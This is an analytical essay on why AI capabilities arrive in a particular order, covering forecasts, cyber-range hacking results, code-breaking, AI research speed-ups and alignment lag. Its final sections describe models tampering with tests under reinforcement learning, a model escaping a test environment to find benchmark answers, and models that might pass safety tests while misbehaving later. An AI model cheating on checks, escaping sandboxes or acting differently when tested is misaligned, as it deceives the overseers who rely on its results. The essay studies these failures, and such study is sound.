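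The leading group fits the feedback explanation, since answer keys and software tests can score all of its tasks. Self-driving also fits if its progress is slow because the remaining failures are rare. Computer use fits less well, because models struggled with tasks that take people a few minutes, even though a developer can reset a virtual computer in moments and have a program check the result. OSWorld, a test of computer use, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying code instead of relying on a screenshot, so inaccurate clicks can't be the whole explanation.

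The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect way to hold difficulty fixed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. All of these tasks had automatic scoring, so neither human time nor the lack of a checker can explain the difference.

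A statistical re-analysis makes computer use look less far behind software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In 2025 the horizon was a few minutes at most for computer use and about 100 minutes for software, so much of the gap between them falls in the range where difficulty barely rises. However, Fithian studied only software tasks, and difficulty may rise differently with task length in computer use.

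Errors in the human completion times are unlikely to account for a 40- to 100-fold gap. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's software data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

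The most serious limitation is the choice of fields. METR points out that nearly all its tests take few resources to run and score, and that researchers may have written them for fields where they expected progress. Management and nursing are largely missing. A comparison almost entirely of fields where feedback takes few resources to get can't show how much slower progress is where it takes more.

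The software trend has continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year.

### Ten forecasts from 2016

Comparing arrival dates with old expert forecasts is another way to control for difficulty, because the experts had already considered how hard the tasks looked. If the feedback explanation is right, AI should have learned tasks earlier than the experts expected when feedback was easy to get, and later when it was hard to get.

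The table applies this test to ten tasks from the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. The forecasts are the survey's medians, rounded to whole years. The choice of tasks, the feedback ratings and the arrival dates are the author's judgements, made with hindsight.

| Task | Feedback | Forecast | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | Cheap | 2022 | 2019, to a slightly lower standard |
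| Write simple algorithms in Python | Cheap | 2024 | 2021 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | Cheap | 2024 | By 2023 |
| Write a good high-school essay | Cheap | 2026 | By 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | Cheap | 2050 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | Cheap | 2060 | 2026, though people still chose many of the questions |
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | Expensive | 2022 | Not by late 2026 |
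| Drive a truck | Mixed | 2027 | Not in general by late 2026 |
| Write a best-selling book | Mixed | 2049 | Not by late 2026 |
| Work as a surgeon | Expensive | 2053 | Not by late 2026 |

All six tasks with cheap feedback arrived early. Laundry folding is late, although the researchers had expected AI to manage it two years before it could write simple Python programs.

The two mathematics results exaggerate the pattern. As of 2026, a task forecast for 2050 or later can have arrived early but can't yet be late. Leaving out every task with a forecast after 2026 removes this bias. That leaves four tasks where feedback is easy to get, which arrived between one and three years early, and laundry, which is more than four years late. These results fit the explanation, but laundry is the only task among them where feedback is hard to get.

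The difficulty explanation can also explain these results. Moravec would have expected laundry to take longer than the researchers predicted, because people underestimate how hard a skill is when it comes easily to them. Writing a best-selling book may be a better test, since Erdil's evolutionary argument implies that AI would write novels early, while the feedback explanation implies that it would do so late. Or perhaps hardly anyone in 2016 foresaw what pretraining would do, and every task involving text or code would arrive earlier than expected for that reason.

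*Forecasting AI Progress* reports that by late 2019 experts expected several near-term milestones sooner than they had before. But forecasts about software were still too cautious in 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest software horizon at the end of the year. By March, she had concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this was much too conservative, because a new model had raised the horizon from about 5 hours to about 12. The margin of error on the 12-hour estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the horizon Faisal reports for November, a working week, is well above 24 hours.

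### Money, attention and the choice of tests

Andrej Karpathy's checklist from November 2025 covered only the environment in which a system practises. In 2026 he added that, besides verifiability, research attention and commercial value cause uneven progress. Either could be the third factor that the feedback explanation leaves out.

Commercial value alone predicts the order badly. A robot that did housework or a car that could drive anywhere would be worth far more than a program that plays Go, yet the Go program came first. Repairing real software is worth more than winning programming contests, yet DeepSeek's R1 improved far more at the contests. Laboratories' current spending on environments has affected recent progress in office work much more than it affected progress in games.

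Research attention is harder to rule out. It is a separate cause if researchers chose chess and Go because people admired good players. But if low feedback cost attracted them, as Tesauro's reasoning suggests, attention is one of the ways low cost led to early success, and the feedback explanation still holds.

These possibilities are easier to separate in fields where researchers persisted even though feedback was hard to get. Researchers have worked on robot arms since the early 1970s and on self-driving cars for decades, but that attention did not produce an early general-purpose robot. Attention probably explains more of the order among fields where feedback was easy to get. Stratego was as suitable for simulation as Go but had far fewer researchers.

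A stronger objection is that the choice of tests is biased, a problem that already weakened Wei's evidence for the verifier's law. Progress on work that no program can score may go unrecorded, and automatic scores can overstate progress. METR found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole of an agent's work instead of relying on automatic scoring.

However, the bias can't explain the whole pattern. Even without a test, we can see that millions of people use AI to write and program while almost nobody owns a robot that can tidy a kitchen. Researchers have also started paying people to judge work that no program can score, and so far models have done worse on that work than on work a program can score.

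The last rival explanation is that simple tasks are easy both to learn and to simulate. This fits backgammon well but prose poorly, because AI could write prose before it could play Stratego well, even though Stratego has short rules and prose doesn't. Simplicity also can't explain why AI got better at Lean-checked mathematics than at laundry, since proving hard theorems isn't simpler than folding a shirt.

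### When practice at one task helps with another

Practising one task often makes a learner better at others. If this effect is strong enough, it hardly matters how hard feedback is to get in a particular field, because the learner can pick up the skill in another field where feedback is easier to get.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, built an economic model of this effect. In the model, doing a task produces data, and data from one task can make AI more productive at another. They call this a spillover. If D_j is the data from task j and W(i, j) is how useful that data is for task i, then:

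effective data for task i = sum over all j of W(i, j) × D_j

productivity at task i = f_i × (effective data)^η

The exponent η lies between 0 and 1, so each additional piece of data helps less than the one before. The factor f_i differs between tasks. Farboodi and colleagues suggest it could be higher for tasks that are easy to verify, because these yield usable data faster.

A made-up example with two tasks shows how much the spillovers matter. Suppose that coding has produced 10,000 units of data and management 100, that f is the same for both, and that η is 0.5. Each task's own data counts in full, and some fraction of it is also useful for the other task:

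| Fraction useful for the other task | Effective data for management | Coding's lead in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 times |
| 1% | 200 | 7.1 times |
| 50% | 5,100 | 1.4 times |

If data from one task doesn't help with the other, a hundredfold difference in data gives coding a large lead over management. If half of the data is useful for both tasks, the lead nearly disappears, even though management still produces just as little data of its own. Feedback cost would then be a poor predictor of which skill comes first.

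Spillovers can also be uneven. In one version of the model, data flows freely among a core group of tasks, but very little reaches the other tasks. AI takes over the core quickly, and the extra output produces more data there, but people continue to do most of the other work. How long this lasts depends partly on how quickly data reaches the outer tasks and partly on how strongly the core tasks reinforce each other, because their growing productivity reduces the incentive to automate anything else.

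If a chain of useful data links every task to every other, AI eventually takes over almost all of them. The last stage is slow because, with a fixed amount of capital, people's share of the work falls as a power of time. If it fell with the square root of time, reaching 1% would take a hundred times as long as reaching 10%. But the model describes which tasks are cheaper to automate, so people may keep doing a task that AI could already do.

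Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that the size of real spillovers is an open question. They cite a study in which models trained on one task also improved at other tasks of the same kind, but had mixed results on different kinds. Results from ARC-AGI-3 and robotics suggest that spillovers can be large, but are weaker where a task depends on physical contact.

### Verifiable and open-ended work

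In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. There should be little gap if practice on code and mathematics transfers fully to work that nobody can score automatically. In their own test, AI agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Narayanan nevertheless thinks the weaknesses behind this result, including limited creativity and judgement, could disappear in the near future.

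METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included similar work. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they were improving at designing tests. A year earlier, METR had rated the best models "clearly below the bar", and by November newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar".

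A gap can widen while both sides improve, so this progress doesn't refute Kapoor and colleagues, but it does show that slow or disputed scoring hasn't stopped progress. It is hard to establish whether the gap is growing, because the tasks on one side take a lot of work to score. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to determine.

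Coding agents also perform unevenly inside companies, but the gap doesn't match the line between verifiable and open-ended work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs. They failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Programmers can usually test such code, so the lack of a checker probably doesn't explain those failures.

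Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally on real work and 41 times as long as Google's. The real tasks were harder to score, but they were also messier and often depended on knowledge of earlier work, so verifiability may account for only part of the difference.

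Open-ended work may also go badly because it is unfamiliar. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that the human effort a job needs depends mainly on its novelty, meaning the share of decisions that the AI's prior doesn't cover. One version of Liang's model gives the human effort per decision as:

effort = n × (1 − 0.8v) + 0.05 × (1 − v) + 0.02

Here n is the job's novelty and v is how fully a program can check the result, both between 0 and 1. The formula gives these values:

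| | No automatic check (v = 0) | Complete automatic check (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Routine job (n = 0.1) | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Novel job (n = 0.8) | 0.87 | 0.18 |

Liang stresses novelty because people must still specify every novel decision, however good the checker is. But in this example a complete check reduces human effort four- to fivefold, about as much as making the job routine does. The 0.8 in the formula is an assumption, so we can't tell from this example which factor matters more in practice. The mathematics of 2026 is better evidence that checking matters. Proving the Riemann hypothesis was about as novel as a task can be, yet a proof arrived while models were still failing to design useful tests.

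### The fields side by side

The table below lists the main cases. Feedback cost is what a developer pays, so the protein archive counts as free. The difficulty ratings are rough judgements, based on the number of attempts where it is known and on human performance where it isn't. The last column gives the explanation that fits better, or "neither" where both are wrong.

| Field | Feedback cost | Difficulty | Available prior | Arrival | Better fit |
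|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Very low | Moderate | Not needed | Early 1990s | Both |
| Recognising objects | Very low | High | Not needed | Early 2010s | Feedback |
| Go | Very low | High | Not needed | 2016 | Difficulty |
| Fluent prose | Very low | High | Not needed | 2020 | Feedback |
| Protein shapes | Very low | High | Knowledge from biology | 2020 | Feedback |
| Driverless taxis | Low for ordinary driving, high for rare dangers | High | Limited | 2020, in a few areas | Both |
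| Short programs | Low | Moderate | Strong, from text and code | 2021 | Feedback, if recorded code counts |
| Walking on rough ground | Low | Moderate | Not needed | By 2022 | Feedback |
| Stratego | Very low | High | Not needed | 2025 | Difficulty |
| Operating a computer by sight | Fairly low | Low for people | Weak | Still behind in 2025 | Neither |
| ARC-AGI-3 puzzles | Very low | Low for people | Strong by late 2026 | 2026 | Neither |
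| Research mathematics | Low | Very high | Strong, from text and proofs | 2026 | Feedback |
| Handling household objects | High | High | Weak | Not by late 2026 | Both |
| Designing useful AI tests | High | Unknown | Moderate | Borderline in late 2026 | Unclear |

The rows aren't independent evidence, since the same language models account for several of them. In both of the "neither" cases, practice was readily available and people found the tasks easy, but models did badly for longer than either explanation would suggest. Part of the difficulty lay in the models' prior, which weakens any defense of the difficulty explanation that calls both tasks intrinsically hard. A better prior probably accounts for the improvement on ARC-AGI-3. Similarly, computer use may have lagged because the internet contains many descriptions of websites but few recordings of people clicking through them.

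## Dangerous capabilities that can be practised cheaply: hacking, code-breaking and AI research

If the ease of getting feedback helped set the order in which useful skills arrived, it should have done the same for harmful ones. A harmful skill should come early if an AI system can practise it entirely on computers and a program can check whether each attempt worked. Many attempts can then run at once, each can restart from a saved copy, and nobody has to grade them. The system must also start out capable enough for some of its first attempts to succeed. Breaking into networks, breaking codes and parts of AI research meet these conditions.

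Erdil's evolutionary version of the difficulty explanation also predicts that these skills would arrive early, because they depend on abstract reasoning that evolution did little to refine. We therefore can't tell from their early arrival which of the two explanations is right, and how models acquired the skills is better evidence.

### Two forecasts and their results

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt (2023) extended measured trends to predict the language models of 2030. According to the paper, the tasks such a model would change most have three features: they use skills in which models are strong compared with people, any outside data they need is quick to collect, and they either split into parts that a model can do reliably or have a clear automatic score. Hacking qualified because it is easy to check whether an exploit (a way of using a software flaw to do something forbidden)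 has worked. A model could also practise on open-source programs before trying to hack anyone else's system.

| Subject | Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Superhuman | Models broke into a hardened test network but failed the hardest challenges on real products |
| Mathematics | Better than most professionals at proving well-posed theorems | Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, as Williams reported |
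| Machine learning research | Models run experiments and write them up; people direct and judge | Roughly as forecast |
| Working without help | Several days of human work | About a working week |
| Assembling a detailed model car by robot | 40% chance | Robots had trouble loading a dishwasher |

Steinhardt predicted the order correctly but gave dates that were too late. One reader argued at the time that if the models of 2030 would greatly speed up AI research, those of 2027 would already speed it up a good deal, so the forecast abilities would arrive before 2030. The correct order supports the feedback explanation less than it seems to, because Steinhardt expected robots to lag for two reasons. The first was that physical data costs more to collect. The second, which belongs to the difficulty explanation, was that evolution has adapted people to physical work, so machines have a higher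 standard to meet.

The other forecast comes from Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, 2024), which tested early Gemini models on persuasion, hacking, spreading copies of themselves and reasoning about themselves. Eight professional forecasters predicted when models would score highly on these tests, and their median dates fell between 2025 and 2029, depending on the capability. Models reached that level in hacking near the early end of the range, if the harder tests of 2026 are a fair substitute for the originals. But a five-year range is easy to get right, and the forecasters were predicting scores on particular tests rather than real attacks.

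A third method needs no estimate of feedback cost. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted a model's overall rating from its release date, then used the rating to predict its scores on tests of programming, hacking and machine learning research. If this works well for hacking, hacking skill must rise largely with general ability. They checked the method on 38 models, but they used a leaderboard of general tests, so the check doesn't show how well the method works for hacking.

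### Why practice networks give clear feedback

A cyber range is a practice network of simulated computers arranged like those of a company. The designer puts a secret on one of the inner machines, and a program checks whether the attacker has retrieved it. If the secret is a long random string, it is practically impossible to guess. After each attempt, the software restores every machine from a saved copy. The attack runs on ordinary software, so the gap between simulation and reality is smaller than in robotics.

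Simpler exercises, called capture-the-flag challenges, involve one or a few flaws. They are quicker to run, but Ghanem explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that they are less realistic and represent defensive monitoring poorly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, therefore built larger networks. The first well-known result came in April 2026, in the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model had been able to do a year earlier. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network that the institute thought would take a person 20 hours.

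| Model | Practice network | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower, an industrial system | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy, a hardened network | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
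| GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The results for GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. The change on Zero Energy is too large to be explained so easily by chance. A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

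Long attacks can seem to become possible very suddenly. If an attack has 32 steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing it is p^32:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |

The calculation helps to explain why a gradual improvement can look like a jump, although real steps aren't independent and a model can retry after a failure. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on the same test was 59% in 2026.

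The institute underestimated the pace. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. At the first rate, task length grows almost threefold a year, and at the second, almost sixfold. METR's doubling times for science questions, maths contests and software were between two and six months in 2025, so hacking seems to have improved about as fast as other automatically scored work.

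### Zero Energy and real targets

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it differs from The Last Ones mainly in that its designers strengthened the security and planted no route in, so the models had to find unplanned weaknesses. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The network took five months to build, and the institute had expected it to stay difficult for much longer.

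The test conditions helped the models in some ways and hindered them in others. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold, though they had no passwords. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search but there were fewer ways in. The models had no internet access, which an attacker would normally have. The institute described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", since solving the range shows what the models can do there, not the upper limit of their abilities.

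The lack of defenders matters most for the feedback explanation, because it lets a model fail hundreds of times on a range without consequence. A real company may notice the intruder, close the gap and call the police. To illustrate, if each action had a 0.5% chance of getting the attacker thrown out, an expert who needed 32 actions would finish 85% of the time, while a model that needed 1,000 would finish 0.7% of the time. Practice without this risk doesn't teach a model to avoid detection, though developers could add the risk by putting simulated defenders on the range.

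Real software is also a harder target than these results suggest. Irregular, a security company, set models goals on real software and hardware, sorted by difficulty:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models failed at the elite level, probably because those challenges were too difficult. The lack of a clear test of success can't explain the failures, since all the challenges had concrete goals. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, another sign that people's ideas of difficulty are an imperfect guide to what is hard for models.

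A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without help, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence that a model can meet the second condition. Results on Irregular's elite challenges suggest that the first may be further off.

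### Hacking skill from ordinary training

Zero Energy gave definite feedback, but it was not especially cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, about 22 times what Mechanize estimates an ordinary programming attempt costs. DeepSeek used 5.3 million attempts in about 650 rounds to train R1-Zero. At Astra's median cost and time, that many attacks would cost about $890 million, and 650 consecutive rounds would take almost 14 months. The models therefore probably learned most of the relevant skills from shorter tasks, including ordinary programming. AISI also believes that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

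Moonshot, a Chinese company, provided a rare direct comparison in October. It planned to let anyone download its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a downloaded model can't be recalled, so it removed material about cyberattacks from the training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

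| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |

The released model, trained without the material, gained 47.7 percentage points over K3, compared with 57.2 for the full version. On this measure, about five-sixths of the improvement came from other training. Removing the material looks more effective when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker who can try many times may hardly notice the difference.

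The other training was extensive. The Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as the same underlying model as K3 with far more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of fields. Practice at fixing bugs, using a command line and recovering from errors would all help with exploiting a flaw. Farboodi and colleagues model this kind of spillover, which appears to be large here.

The comparison leaves some doubt about how large the effect is. K3's original pretraining data probably included plenty about computer security, so the released model started with some knowledge of the subject. Moonshot decided what counted as cyberattack material, and some useful practice may have remained under other names. The test is also Moonshot's own. In a US government evaluation published by NIST, K3 scored 32% on a different test of exploits, so the similarity to Moonshot's 33.3% may be a coincidence.

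Even so, the result means that forecasters using the feedback explanation should consider the cost of the cheapest practice that teaches a skill, which may be harmless work that companies have good reason to expand. A developer who refuses to build practice networks for hacking would therefore delay the skill only a little.

### Code-breaking

Practice at code-breaking is even easier to score. The attacker can choose a secret key, encrypt a message with it, try to recover the key and instantly compare the result with the original. The attacker can create unlimited exercises this way, and because everything happens on their own computer, no defender can interfere. Many encryption systems also rely on mathematical problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, it takes some work to find by hand the two primes whose product is 8,633, but anyone given 89 and 97 can quickly multiply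 them to check the answer.

A learner that never succeeds gains nothing from being able to check its guesses quickly. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. Cryptographers make the problem easier by studying weakened ciphers, with shorter keys or fewer rounds of scrambling. A method that breaks a weakened cipher may still fail on the full one, so breaking the full cipher usually takes a new idea.

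On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. These are flaws in the underlying mathematics, so they are as old as the methods themselves. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in use.

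The companies told the US government before releasing their public statement, which deliberately leaves out the algorithms' names and the methods and exact dates of discovery. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards, newer systems designed to resist quantum computers, because these rely on different mathematics. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Both companies still brought forward their own switch to the post-quantum standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish sooner.

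Not every weakness in a cipher leads to a practical attack. Cryptographers would call a cipher broken if someone could recover its 128-bit key in 2^100 steps instead of 2^128, but at a billion steps per second the attack would still take about 40 trillion years. The statement doesn't specify whether the new findings are of this kind or closer to practical use, how much the researchers contributed, or whether the models had practised on ciphers or only on general mathematics.

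The timing of code-breaking resembles that of mathematics. Anyone could have easily tested attacks on these systems since they were introduced, yet nobody published the weaknesses until models could do original mathematical work. Easy testing may explain why code-breaking came before dangerous skills that need a laboratory, but not why it came in 2026.

### AI research

Feedback in AI research ranges from some of the cheapest in science to some of the most expensive. A researcher can test a new training method on a small model and measure the loss within an hour. An hour on eight H100 chips costs about $19 at the March 2026 price of $2.35 per chip per hour. At the same price, a large training run on 20,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $102 million, more than five million times as much, and would produce a single final result.

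Researchers therefore test ideas on small models and scale up only the best. Some ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one, a problem similar to the sim-to-real gap. If the feedback explanation is right, AI should take over the small experiments early and improve more slowly at deciding which large runs are worth the money. OpenAI's internal results fit this prediction only loosely, because its agents failed at most of the complex programming tasks involved in running finished models, even though programmers can usually test that kind of work.

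Faster work on one part of research may not speed up the whole by much. If a fraction f of the time goes on work that AI makes s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose programming takes 40% of a project's time and becomes ten times as fast. The whole project then runs 1.6 times as fast, and even instant programming would raise that only to 1.7. To double the project's speed, AI has to halve its total time, which includes time spent waiting for experiments.

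The two main reports from late 2026 seem to conflict. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used the company's internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. It attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more computing power and investment.

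Both reports could be right. The companies may use AI differently, and they measured different things. METR looked at well-specified tasks, where feedback is easiest to get, so progress on them could become twice as fast while broader abilities improved at the old pace. The formula also shows how a company could have AI do most of its programming and still see only a modest overall gain.

Each report has a weakness as evidence. METR is independent, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Google DeepMind was describing itself, and a month later one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building later models a major factor in the company's recent gains. Anthropic judged itself more cautiously than METR did. In November it announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress,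 but it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

### Will alignment research lag behind?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. If models speed up the work that is easiest to score, they may improve AI's capabilities faster than its alignment. A new training method that raises a mathematics score has probably worked, but one that makes a model seem more honest may only have taught it to hide its dishonesty. Researchers also can't answer the most important question, whether a method will still work on a much more capable model, until that model exists.

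Showing with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure, by the same calculation as for fatal car accidents. At $7.50 each, that costs $225,000, which a large company can afford. But the result is valid only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A model that recognises the tests could pass all 30,000 and still misbehave later, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal it.

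However, there are good reasons to doubt that the lag will be large. Researchers can train a hidden fault into a model, ask an AI agent to find it, and check the agent's answer against the fault they planted. They can also count how many attempts to make a model break its rules succeed. Many such experiments use existing models and need no large training run, so each attempt may cost less than an attempt in capability research. General skill at programming and running experiments is useful in both fields. Capability research also has parts that are hard to score, such as choosing which ideas deserve a $100 million run.

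METR's results on designing tests of AI systems are some evidence on this question, because alignment researchers do a lot of that work and people have to judge the results. In a year, the best models went from clearly inadequate to borderline adequate. That is slower than in mathematics, where they went from school competitions to famous open problems. The most likely outcome is an uneven lag, in which AI helps early with finding known kinds of fault and much later with judging whether a safety method will work in systems nobody has built yet. Even a delay of a year or two could matter if capabilities improve at the rate METR estimates for Anthropic.

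### Cheating on flawed checkers

Cheap automatic feedback can also create a dangerous tendency by itself, because practice against a flawed checker can teach a model to cheat. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard programming task. In 14 it works honestly and succeeds three times. In the other two it tampers with the tests, and both pass. With five passes out of 16, each pass has an advantage of +1.48 and each failure −0.67, which gives these averages:

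| Behaviour | Passes | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 3 of 14 | −0.21 |
| Cheating | 2 of 2 | +1.48 |

Training reinforces the three honest successes, but on average it discourages honest work and encourages cheating. If all 14 honest attempts had passed, every advantage would be zero and training would not favour cheating. The incentive to cheat is therefore strongest on tasks that a model can rarely do properly, and developers favour hard tasks because easy ones no longer teach the model anything.

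Cheating becomes more serious when the model is also good at hacking. Constantin recounts that in August, Kimi K3 escaped from a closed test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. A model less skilled at hacking would have had to attempt the task without them.

In December, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for AI agents across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*:

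| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheated least, so training on automatic scores evidently doesn't make frequent cheating inevitable. The cheating rates of Google's two models differ almost eightfold, so a company's general approach can't explain all the variation. Better checkers, penalties for cheating and differences in ability could all contribute, but the rates alone don't show which did. Gray Swan could count only the cheating it detected, so a model that hid its cheating well would appear to cheat less than it did.

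## Dangerous capabilities with slow feedback: biology, persuasion, physical force and strategy

The feedback explanation also predicts that AI systems will learn some dangerous skills well after they learn to hack. These are skills for which an attempt can be scored only through a laboratory experiment, a human reaction, a physical machine or years of events, so practice is slow and expensive.

AI can contribute to harm by advising a person or by acting alone, and the prediction differs between the two. An adviser can learn from what people have written, and the person supplies the skills it lacks. A system that acts alone needs every skill the task requires.

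| Skill | Advising a person | Acting alone | What scores an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Explaining why an experiment failed | Running a laboratory | An experiment, after days or weeks |
| Persuasion | Drafting a speech | Talking to voters | A change of opinion, after minutes or weeks |
| Physical force | Recommending a target | Controlling the weapon | A flight or a fight |
| Long-term strategy | Assessing a plan | Running a company or campaign | Events, after months or years |

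### Biology on a computer

Biologists have published a great deal about their methods, so a language model can learn about laboratory work from text alone. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, measures this knowledge with 322 questions about practical problems in virology. To get a question right, a test-taker must select every correct statement and no others. A question with five statements has 32 possible answers, so guessing rarely works.

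Human experts score about 22% on a virology test, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026). By April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. On a similar test about the human pathogens that most worry biosecurity experts, 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, while experts scored 31%, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Many questions in such tests are now too easy to show differences between models, but Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult questions.

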